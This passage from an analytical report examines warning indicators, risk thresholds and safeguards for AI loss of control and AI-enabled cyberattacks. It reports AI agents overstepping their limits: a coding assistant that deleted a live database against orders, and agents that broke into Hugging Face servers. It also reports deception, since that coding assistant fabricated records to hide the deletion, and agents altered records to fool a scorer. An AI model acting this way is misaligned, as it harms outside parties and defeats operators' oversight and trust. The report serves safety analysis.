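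A few months earlier, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, had proposed a way to organise such evidence in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which adapts the warning lists that intelligence analysts used during the Cold War. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. An *indicator* is a behaviour to look for because it could signal progress toward that state. An *indication* is a documented case of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in ordinary use.

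| Indicator | Behaviour to watch for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, including by leaving out key facts |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what people allowed |
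| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation after seeming to learn the right one |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated use |

Goal misgeneralisation is the least familiar of these. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right.

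IST then grades the overall situation on a scale from 0 to 5. "Production" here means ordinary use as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Main criteria, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or indications that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
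| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrective measures don't work and harm is occurring at scale, or a system is pursuing its own objectives with effects that spread through critical infrastructure |

The indicators overlap, so one act can count under several of them and artificially raise the level. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite orders not to change anything. It then made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this case as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but also describe it as isolated and quickly contained. An isolated production incident fits Level 2, while a case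 with three indicators and measurable harm fits Level 4. All three labels are based largely on the same cover-up. Counting each act under only one indicator would reduce the double counting.

Some indicators are also too broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files, and they treat these flaws as goal misgeneralisation. The flaws may just be bad programming, and if ordinary mistakes count as indications, the world can never return to Level 0.

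More seriously, the levels combine where the behaviour occurs, how often, how many kinds there are, how much harm results, and whether people can still reverse it. The scale has no clear place for a single laboratory accident that does enormous damage, because it would be both rare and severe. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 more simply, by whether people can still reverse the situation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades incidents by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Severity and persistence seem a better basis for rating one incident, with frequency recorded separately.

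### Where the 2026 incidents fall on the scale

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the scale before these incidents and do not say what the current level is. The ratings below are therefore an independent interpretation of their criteria, not IST's ratings.

| Incident | Suggested level | Case for a different level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 3 | 1, because it began in a test; 4, because agents altered records and harmed another company |
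| Anthropic's three incidents | 2 | 1, for the same reason; 3, because three different models did similar things |
| AISI's 122 runs | 1 | 2, if other researchers have found the same behaviour |

OpenAI's agents gained access without permission and worked together to get around human control, so the same system showed two indicators. Because people regained control, the incident stays below Level 4 under Verma's rule.

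The largest disagreement is over the word "production". The main OpenAI model was an internal prototype, but the Hugging Face servers it attacked were in everyday use. Judging by where the damage occurred makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could harm any number of companies with an unreleased model and remain at Level 1.

The criteria for Level 4 are also ambiguous, because the original lists most of them without specifying whether meeting one is enough. If it is, the altered records might qualify as strategic concealment, although the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than OpenAI's security staff. If all are necessary, the incident doesn't reach Level 4, because such cases aren't widespread. As for a "consistent pattern", the law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that two disclosures in nine days don't establish one across the industry. However, one of the people who investigated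 the attack calls it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Reasonable assessors could therefore rate the Hugging Face attack anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4, which is too wide a range for a scale that is supposed to trigger a response. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks also lacked a clear threshold for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

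### Were these only faulty tests?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's aims. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a model that had been told it was offline had some reason to think a real company was part of the exercise. OpenAI's tests also ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

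The objection is right about rates, so nobody should use these tests to forecast how often break-ins will happen in ordinary use. But a much lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If the rate were a hundred times lower and people ran a thousand times as many comparable tasks, there would be ten times as many break-ins.

The misconfiguration is a weaker reason to set the incidents aside. A misconfigured test gives an agent an opportunity to cause harm, and companies that use AI agents will misconfigure things too. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on, although in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents saw that the attack was unauthorised and joined it, while others refused. Because agents in similar conditions behaved differently, a measure of tendency should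 capture how often they proceed and how often they refuse.

Mythos 5 went wrong differently. It noted early on that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned that it must be in a simulation. It behaved worse because it mistook reality for a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises one. Closing the internet connection wouldn't correct this mistake. Anthropic finds it encouraging that its newest model stopped on its own, but accepts that three uncontrolled cases can't show that newer models are safer.

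The right remedy still depends on the cause. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by checking the connection. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so checking the settings would not have been enough.

### Counting near misses

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA argues that people find such incidents easy to dismiss because they did no serious harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a method that makes near misses harder to dismiss. Since 1979 it has analysed events at nuclear power plants as possible *accident precursors*. Its analysts take what went wrong as given, such as a failed backup pump, and estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and allowed damage to the reactor core. An event is a precursor if that probability is at least one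 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent departing from its instructions has a 5% chance of gaining outside access, an agent with access has a 20% chance of going unnoticed long enough to do serious damage, and an unnoticed agent has a 1% chance of resisting correction.

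| Near miss | Steps that remained | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard blocks the agent's attempt to gain access | 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The agent gains access, and staff notice and stop it | 0.20 × 0.01 | 1 in 500 |

In one month, a developer records 40 blocked attempts and one case of access, which add up to 0.006 expected losses of control. The next month it records 10 blocked attempts and five cases of access, which add up to 0.011. Near misses have fallen from 41 to 15, but the risk they represent has nearly doubled.

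The probabilities are hard to estimate reliably because an AI developer has no long record of failure rates and would have to rely mostly on judgement. It helps to find out what the agent would have done next. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances.

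Analysts should also avoid counting related events separately. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same exercise and hit the same organisation, so they are closer to one near miss than to four. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board and influenced one another, so analysts should treat their attack as one large event. Multiplying probabilities as if the agents were independent would give a meaningless result.

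A near-miss count also needs the right denominator. Anthropic found one affected run in every 23,501 it reviewed, but many of those runs may never have had an open connection. The rate among runs with an open connection would better measure tendency, and it is probably higher.

Even rough scores could have changed the response to OpenAI's alert of 27 June. The on-call staff had already linked the scanning to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. The alert had an explanation, so it seemed to need no further action as an ordinary security matter. Treating it as a precursor would have shown, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, that they had left their task and gained access they shouldn't have had.

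## Setting the level at which a warning is given

A metric can serve as a warning only if people have decided beforehand at what value they will act. They need to set two levels. The *risk threshold* is the level at which the risk is unacceptable without further safeguards. The *early-warning threshold* is lower, so that there is time to finish the safeguards before the risk gets that high. Choosing the risk threshold means judging how much harm a society will accept. The gap between the two thresholds then depends mostly on how fast the risk is growing and how long the safeguards take.

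### Yellow lines and red lines

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls the two levels the yellow line and the red line. It plots capability against safety and argues that AI should develop roughly along the 45-degree line, where both improve at the same rate. The red lines lie where capability is high and safety is low, and mark potentially catastrophic and irreversible outcomes in five areas: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. A model needs only basic testing until it reaches the yellow line, and much stronger assurance once it is past it.

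The graph usefully shows that better safety moves a model away from the red line, even if its capability stays the same. But the axes have no units and neither line has a value, so a developer couldn't use the graph to decide when to act. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that scientists would first have to agree on where the boundaries lie.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closer to a working system and contains three kinds of level. Google published version 3.1 in April, and it was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

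| Google's term | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Critical capability level | The model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards |
| Alert threshold | The model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment |
| Tracked capability level (new in 2026) | The model could contribute to significant but not severe harm |

Only the alert threshold is an early-warning threshold. A tracked level is a risk threshold for a smaller harm. Google has defined only two tracked levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. For cyberattacks, it has defined an alert threshold but no tracked level.

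Google calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". If progress makes the buffer too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. Rijo describes the alert threshold as slightly below the critical level, which could be too close if AI abilities double every few months.

### Working out the level from the lead time

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) classifies warnings by lead time, the time from the warning to the unsafe event. A warning is too late if its lead time is shorter than the robot's reaction time plus a safety margin. A warning that comes extremely early doesn't count as a success either, because otherwise a system that warned constantly would get a perfect score.

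For an AI model, the required lead time has two parts. Safeguards take R months to put in place, and tests are M months apart. The tests matter because the model may cross the warning level the day after a test, and nobody would find out until the next one. If the measure doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^((R + M)/D) over the whole period, so

warning level = risk threshold ÷ 2^((R + M)/D)

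Suppose safeguards take six months and tests are three months apart, so the measure could grow for nine months before safeguards are ready. If it doubles every four months, it grows 4.8-fold in that time, so the warning level is 21% of the risk threshold. If it doubles every seven months, the warning level is 41%. With an invented risk threshold of a 40-hour time horizon, the developer should warn at about 8 hours in the first case and 16 in the second.

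| Months to build safeguards | Months between tests | Warning level if D = 4 | Warning level if D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 21% | 41% |
| 6 | 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 35% | 55% |
| 12 | 3 | 7% | 23% |

A warning at 7% of the threshold would go off for so many models that people would probably ignore it. A developer that needs a year to build its safeguards would do better to build part of them in advance.

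The warning level also depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. A developer that relied on the first estimate would have set its warning level at 46%. At the faster rate, the measure would rise from 46% to the risk threshold in 5.3 months. The safeguards take six months, so they would be late even if the developer noticed the crossing immediately. It is therefore safer to use the shortest doubling time that the evidence reasonably supports.

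Raman and colleagues suggest a simpler margin for models with open weights, such as a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. If ability doubles at a steady rate, this gives only one doubling of notice, or four months if D = 4. But they intend the margin mainly to cover test errors and unreliable safeguards, and a developer needs to allow for these separately from the notice it needs. If its tests might understate a model's ability by a factor of 1.5, the 21% should become 14%.

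### When growth jumps or the scale misleads

The formula assumes steady growth, but scores often jump when a developer releases a new model. If the best model is at 20% of the risk threshold and the next is five times as capable, the next model will reach the threshold with no warning. A developer can allow for a jump by also dividing the warning level by the size of the jump. If one release could double the score, the 21% warning level becomes about 10%. If much larger jumps are plausible, no warning level will work, and the safeguards have to be ready before training ends. Testing checkpoints during training helps because it splits one large jump into several smaller ones.

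Scores on some scales also can't keep doubling. Suppose the risk threshold is a score of 80% on a benchmark. Taking 21% of that gives a warning level of 17%. But if the *odds* of solving a task double every four months, they are 4 at the threshold and 0.84 nine months earlier, which is a score of 46%. A warning at 17% would come about eight months earlier than necessary.

For long attacks, the formula errs in the other direction. Suppose the risk threshold is a 50% chance of completing a 32-step attack, and the error rate at each step halves every four months. The formula gives a warning level of about 10% of runs completed, but the model would reach that level less than seven months before the threshold. Nine months before the threshold, it would complete only 3% of runs, although it would already be about 90% reliable at each step. In general, the developer should translate the risk threshold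 into a quantity that grows steadily, and apply the formula to that.

### Missed crossings and false alarms

A well-chosen level is still no help if the tests fail to detect that a model has crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test has demonstrated as the estimate of a model's ability. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they have shown a model to be above a given level is

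1 − e^(−k × distance above the level)

where k is the sensitivity. When the model first reaches the level, the distance is zero, and so is the chance of detection. Tests aimed only at the risk threshold will therefore detect the crossing late. Suppose k is 1 per doubling (an invented value). With a warning level at half the threshold, there is a 63% chance that the tests detect the first crossing before the model reaches the second. At 21% of the threshold, the chance is 89%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current best models and tests for more severe dangers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it.

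Their model assumes that a test never overstates a model's ability. Real tests do, and when dangerous models are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, meaning that they will lead to a crossing of the risk threshold within the lead time. A test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
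|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct. The metric is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to 32% and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.6%.

Lowering the warning level catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. If the test at the lower level caught 98% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, it would find four more dangerous models and raise 190 more false alarms. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) found a similar problem when AI models watched videos and had to warn of accidents. The more sensitive models gave more warnings but not more correct ones, because the extra warnings came before any risk was visible.

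Running a second test on the 140 flagged models works better. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 50 alarms would remain, and 81% of them would be right. The second test would also wrongly clear four or five of the dangerous models, so a developer shouldn't drop all precautions because one test clears a model. Developers could also use the first test only on models that a cheap screen has already picked out. If 30% of those were dangerous, 79% of the test's alarms would be right.

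### When an alarm justifies the cost

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. The rule is to act when

probability of danger × harm the safeguard would prevent > cost of the safeguard

The trigger is therefore the cost divided by the harm prevented. Suppose the firms in the phishing example consider each step separately when deciding how to respond to a new AI model. All the figures are invented.

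| Step | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test staff and filters more often | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% |
| Use a stricter email filter for a year | $600,000 | $4 million | 15% |
| Replace all logins | $3 million | $6 million | 50% |

Before any test, the probability is 5%, and only the extra testing is worthwhile. One alarm raises the probability to 32%, which makes the stricter filter worthwhile too. A second alarm raises it to 81%, and the firms should then also replace the logins.

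A step's trigger is lower still if the step can be reversed. The tighter filter costs $50,000 a month, mostly in blocked legitimate emails. Suppose the firms can return to the old filter after two months if a follow-up test (assumed to be always right) clears the model. A false alarm then costs $100,000 instead of $600,000, and the trigger falls from 15% to just under 3%. The firms should therefore tighten the filter even before the first test. They can't do the same with the new logins, because they can't recover most of the money spent on them.

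The warning level should also depend on how much time is left. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes a scheme for public hazard warnings in which the level can rise as a hazard gets closer, even if its severity and certainty stay the same. For example, a 32% chance of crossing the threshold in two years might justify only more tests, but the same chance in nine months would be a reason to start work on safeguards that take six months to build.

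The rule gives the wrong answer if the person applying it doesn't bear all the harm. If a developer would suffer only a tenth of the damage, a rule that gives a trigger of 5% for society gives 50% for the developer. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that the people exposed to AI cyber risks are poorly placed to make their concerns heard. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. This seems right at least for the risk threshold, since developers have a direct financial interest in setting it high.

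Raman and colleagues would also object to applying the rule at the risk threshold. They hold that no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid an intolerable risk. A cost comparison is easier to defend at the early-warning threshold, where a mistake usually means wasted preparation. Near the risk threshold, the same comparison could justify risking an irreversible disaster because its estimated probability was small, and that estimate is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

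### Fixed cut-offs or probabilities

Most developers use fixed thresholds, but often define them in words. Jackson and colleagues object to terms such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" because they let a developer decide after the test whether a model has crossed the threshold. They also find that many thresholds leave out the baseline for comparison, or don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A model may help a novice a great deal but barely help an expert, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, only 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers.

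A few developers have used numbers, and Jackson and colleagues collected these examples.

| Developer | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|
| Magic | For an expert attacker, the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure falls at least tenfold |
| Meta | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more to find |
| OpenAI (2023, later dropped) | Operators become more than twice as productive at key cyber tasks |
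| xAI | An attack causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

Testers could try to measure the first three before release. xAI's figure defines a harm to prevent, so someone would have to estimate how likely a model is to contribute to it. None of the four is a warning level, but the lead-time formula can give one. If the cost reduction used in Magic's threshold doubled every four months, the nine-month warning level would be a 2.1-fold reduction. OpenAI's abandoned figure is close to that, although it refers to productivity rather than cost.

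Raman and colleagues describe two ways to apply a numerical threshold when the measurement is uncertain. A developer can compare the threshold with the average estimate of uplift or with the upper end of its confidence interval. The choice can reverse the result. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, AI multiplied beginners' success rate by 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, the models would pass on the average estimate but fail on the upper end. Using the upper end is better for severe risks, because a developer then can't clear its model with a small, inconclusive trial and has to run a larger one.

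Safety assessments often can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Google's latest, for Gemini 4 Argon, could not rule this out for various thresholds (thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A framework with yes-or-no cut-offs should specify in advance whether "can't rule out" counts as yes.

A probabilistic threshold accounts for uncertainty directly. For example, a developer might have to act once the estimated chance that its model makes attacks ten times cheaper reaches 10%. The developer can revise the estimate when attackers or defences change, and can see it rising toward the limit.

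The case for cut-offs is that they are simple and easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a model scored above 60% on a named test. It is much harder to show that a company's estimate of 8% should have been 12%, especially when experts with the same evidence disagree as widely as those in SaferAI's workshop did. A company that wanted to avoid acting could adjust its assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit. It could also stay below a cut-off by making only a half-hearted effort to bring out a model's abilities, but an outside tester could expose that by repeating the test.

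A developer can get most of both advantages by using probabilities to choose the cut-off. In the four-node network used earlier, the probability of unacceptable risk was 28% after a model passed the test and 37% after a field report also appeared. If the limit is 30%, the developer can publish a simple rule that it will act when a model has passed the test and a field report has appeared. Anyone can check whether the developer followed the rule, and experts can recalculate the rule on fixed dates.

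Changes to an alert threshold between those dates deserve suspicion. Google allows itself to move a threshold after a model reaches it, provided that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible in principle, because an alert that is always on gives no new warning. But the company making that judgement also wants to release the model. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version of the framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Publishing every change to an alert threshold, with the reason, would be an easy way to address this.

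### Which baseline to use over time

A threshold based on uplift also needs a baseline, which can change over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, compares fixed and marginal baselines. With a fixed baseline, the developer compares every model with what people could do at a set date, such as 2023. With a marginal baseline, the developer compares the model with whatever is already available, including other companies' models.

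The marginal approach can lead to "risk creep", the gradual build-up that Jackson and colleagues warned of. If the limit is a 20% increase per model and five successive models each add 15%, every model passes, but the risk doubles. A careless competitor can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Raman and colleagues call comparing each open-weight release with the last a slippery slope, because nobody can withdraw the weights.

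A fixed baseline prevents this, but it may hold back only one developer. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, criminals can use that model instead. Under the cost rule, the careful developer would then bear the full burden of its safeguards while preventing very little harm. The Forum also objects that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline gradually becomes less relevant.

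Some developers combine a fixed baseline with one that changes as other models are released. According to Rijo, Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

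These exceptions are understandable for a single release, but they let every developer use the others' models as its excuse, and each may be right that its own release adds little. A warning should therefore always depend on the fixed baseline, even if competition affects what the developer does next. The developer could report both figures, for example that a model adds 15% to the risk from existing models and brings the risk to twice its 2023 level. Only a rule that binds all the leading developers would remove the disadvantage of acting on the second figure.

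## From a warning to action

A warning saves time only if people have agreed beforehand what they will do when it comes. A developer that starts choosing safeguards after a metric crosses its warning level will use part of the lead time choosing them, and will be doing so when it wants to release the model. SaferAI proposes deciding in advance how strong each safeguard must be at each level of risk.

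### Pairing a risk reading with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues start with a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk a developer commits not to exceed, preferably stated as a probability and a severity per year. They then pair thresholds so that if a key risk indicator reaches a certain value, a key control indicator must reach a corresponding one. Any two of the tolerance, the risk reading and the required strength of the safeguard determine the third. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench must protect it from theft at security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

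The phishing example shows how to calculate such a pair. Suppose the firms will tolerate two major losses a year (an invented figure). The risk indicator is the share of recipients who act on a phishing email, and the control indicator is the share of phishing emails that the filter lets through. With 10,000 attempts a year and a 1% chance that an act leads to a major loss, the firms need

10,000 × share let through × share who act × 0.01 ≤ 2

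| What the firms fix | What follows |
|---|---|
| They tolerate 2 losses, and 54% of recipients act | The filter can let through at most 3.7% |
| They tolerate 2 losses, and the filter lets through 10% | At most 20% of recipients can act |
| 54% of recipients act, and the filter lets through 10% | The firms are accepting 5.4 losses a year |

The last row describes an organisation that never set a tolerance. Campos and colleagues think most AI developers are in this position, accepting whatever risk their safeguards leave. The middle row is also common, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks. A developer that can't strengthen its safeguards can stay within its tolerance only by limiting what its models can do. Campos and colleagues recommend that it pause development until the safeguards are good enough.

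A pair is only as reliable as the risk model behind it. If the criminals doubled their attempts, the filter in the first row would have to let through no more than 1.9%, so the firms would have to recalculate their pairs whenever outside conditions changed. Campos and colleagues accept that linking test scores to damage in this way is still difficult.

Nobody can tell whether a control reading is good enough without a required value to compare it with. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a 4.8-fold improvement. But Astra is also much better at hacking. If each request that got through could do more than 4.8 times as much harm, the risk from misuse would have risen despite the better refusals (leaving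 aside OpenAI's other safeguards).

### Matching safeguards to steps

Each safeguard acts on a particular step, so a developer can use its map of the pathway to decide which safeguards to prepare. The control indicators below are suggestions.

| Step | Safeguard | Possible control indicator |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal asks a model for help | Refusals, output filters, access for approved users only | Share of disguised harmful requests that get through |
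| The attack exploits a software flaw | Early access for defenders, faster patching | Share of flaws fixed before attackers are likely to use them |
| An AI agent gains access nobody gave it | Isolation from the internet and other systems | Share of staged escape attempts that succeed |
| The agent goes unnoticed | Monitoring that can stop the run | Minutes from escape to pause |

Filters can redirect a suspicious request instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated classifiers that send such requests to an older model with weaker hacking skills. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality, so the developer can make the filter more sensitive.

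Developers can prepare much of this before a model exists. Campos and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance, the thresholds and the required safeguards while planning the training run. The developer can estimate which thresholds the model will cross by using scaling laws, which predict performance from the resources used in training. The work left for later is taking the measurements and searching for risks that nobody foresaw. Planning early also lets people set the standard before they are under pressure to meet a release date.

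Containment is one of the slowest safeguards to build because it can mean rebuilding the computer systems a developer uses to train its models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began moving its research work into better isolated environments. Four weeks after the company discovered the incident, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them. OpenAI sensibly moved safety research first, because that research helps decide when the rest can resume.

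Monitoring was quicker to expand but takes more computing power to run. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default improves on the handling of the June alert, when on-call staff found an explanation and let the test continue. It also limits the response time to about an hour, while the fastest run on AISI's hardest simulation took five hours. An agent could still copy data or leave a message in that hour, so monitoring can't replace isolation.

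Patching, which is outside the developer's control, may take longest of all. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced a programme to give vetted defenders stronger models, and described Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and proposes fixes. Such tools speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, because people still have to check each fix and thousands of organisations have to install it. If defenders using AI found 100 flaws a month and the maintainers could fix 40 (invented figures), the backlog would grow by 60 a month, and attackers with a similar model could find the same flaws. Early access therefore works best when the developer also pays for help with repairs.

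Some safeguards don't exist yet. Once a model is capable of serious harm, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that it won't cause any, for example from a reliable way to detect deception in the model's internal workings. In early 2025, they knew of no method that could give strong assurance of this kind for large language models. Developers can't schedule the breakthrough needed to create one, so they can't calculate an early-warning threshold for that danger from the time the safeguard takes to build.

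### OpenAI's cyber warnings in 2026

OpenAI's classification of its models' hacking ability is the best public record of a developer acting on its own warnings. OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The level above, Critical, is for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

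The first signs came in 2025. Scores on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles, rose from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August to 76% for its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In the latter model's system card, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold. On 10 December, it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach it. The next three steps followed in 2026.

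| Date | OpenAI's judgement | Work held back | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution | The launch went ahead with extra safeguards | Suspicious requests go to a weaker model |
| 7 August | Can't rule out that Astra is Critical | Internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | Not yet released |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Some small experimental training runs; the largest run had restarted on 28 August | Advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers |

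The February decision used what OpenAI calls "canary thresholds". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that staff studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid detection. They chose one test for each skill. A model had to pass all three to count as possibly High, but passing didn't prove that it was High, because the tests had no active defenders and less clutter than a real network.

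GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the consistency test, which used flaws in real web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three runs out of 102. If this test made the difference, chance may have affected when a model first passed, and OpenAI was right to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without waiting for certainty. The two models did equally well on the puzzles that had given the early signal, so that score was no longer useful.

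In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced Astra's possible Critical rating, a day after the company reached that conclusion from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused some work, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. By September, it had firmer evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. It also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the underlying computer.

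It is harder to say how much of the delay these warnings caused. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks. In August it cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to slow down, but in September it dated the pause from the incident. The damage to another company may have done more to stop work than any test score.

### How much lead time the warnings gave

| From | To | Time |
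|---|---|---|
| Planning for High (10 December) | High, as a precaution (5 February) | 8 weeks |
| High, as a precaution (5 February) | Critical not ruled out (7 August) | 6 months |
| Critical not ruled out (7 August) | Critical (1 September) | 25 days |

The 25 days overstate the warning OpenAI had internally. Astra already existed on 7 August, and it probably had the same abilities then as on 1 September, when OpenAI had finished checking. If the danger was that Astra itself would attack something during training, the lead time was therefore zero. If the danger was misuse by criminals, OpenAI had about four weeks, because it began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI could have extended that period by delaying the release, but other companies that needed time to patch their systems had no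 way to extend it.

The High rating in February is better seen as the early warning, and it gave OpenAI a useful six months. OpenAI spent that time mostly on one pathway. The safeguards tied to the High rating were meant to stop criminals from using the model, and OpenAI improved them with each release. Meanwhile, its own monitoring still didn't cover all training and testing in which models used tools, and that is where its agents escaped in July. The warning came early enough, but OpenAI linked it to safeguards for the wrong step. A developer that ties misuse filters to a hacking score should also tie the isolation of its own agents to that score.

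Later events suggest that OpenAI has corrected some of this. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September incident is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July attack, because nobody knew in advance what the system would have to catch.

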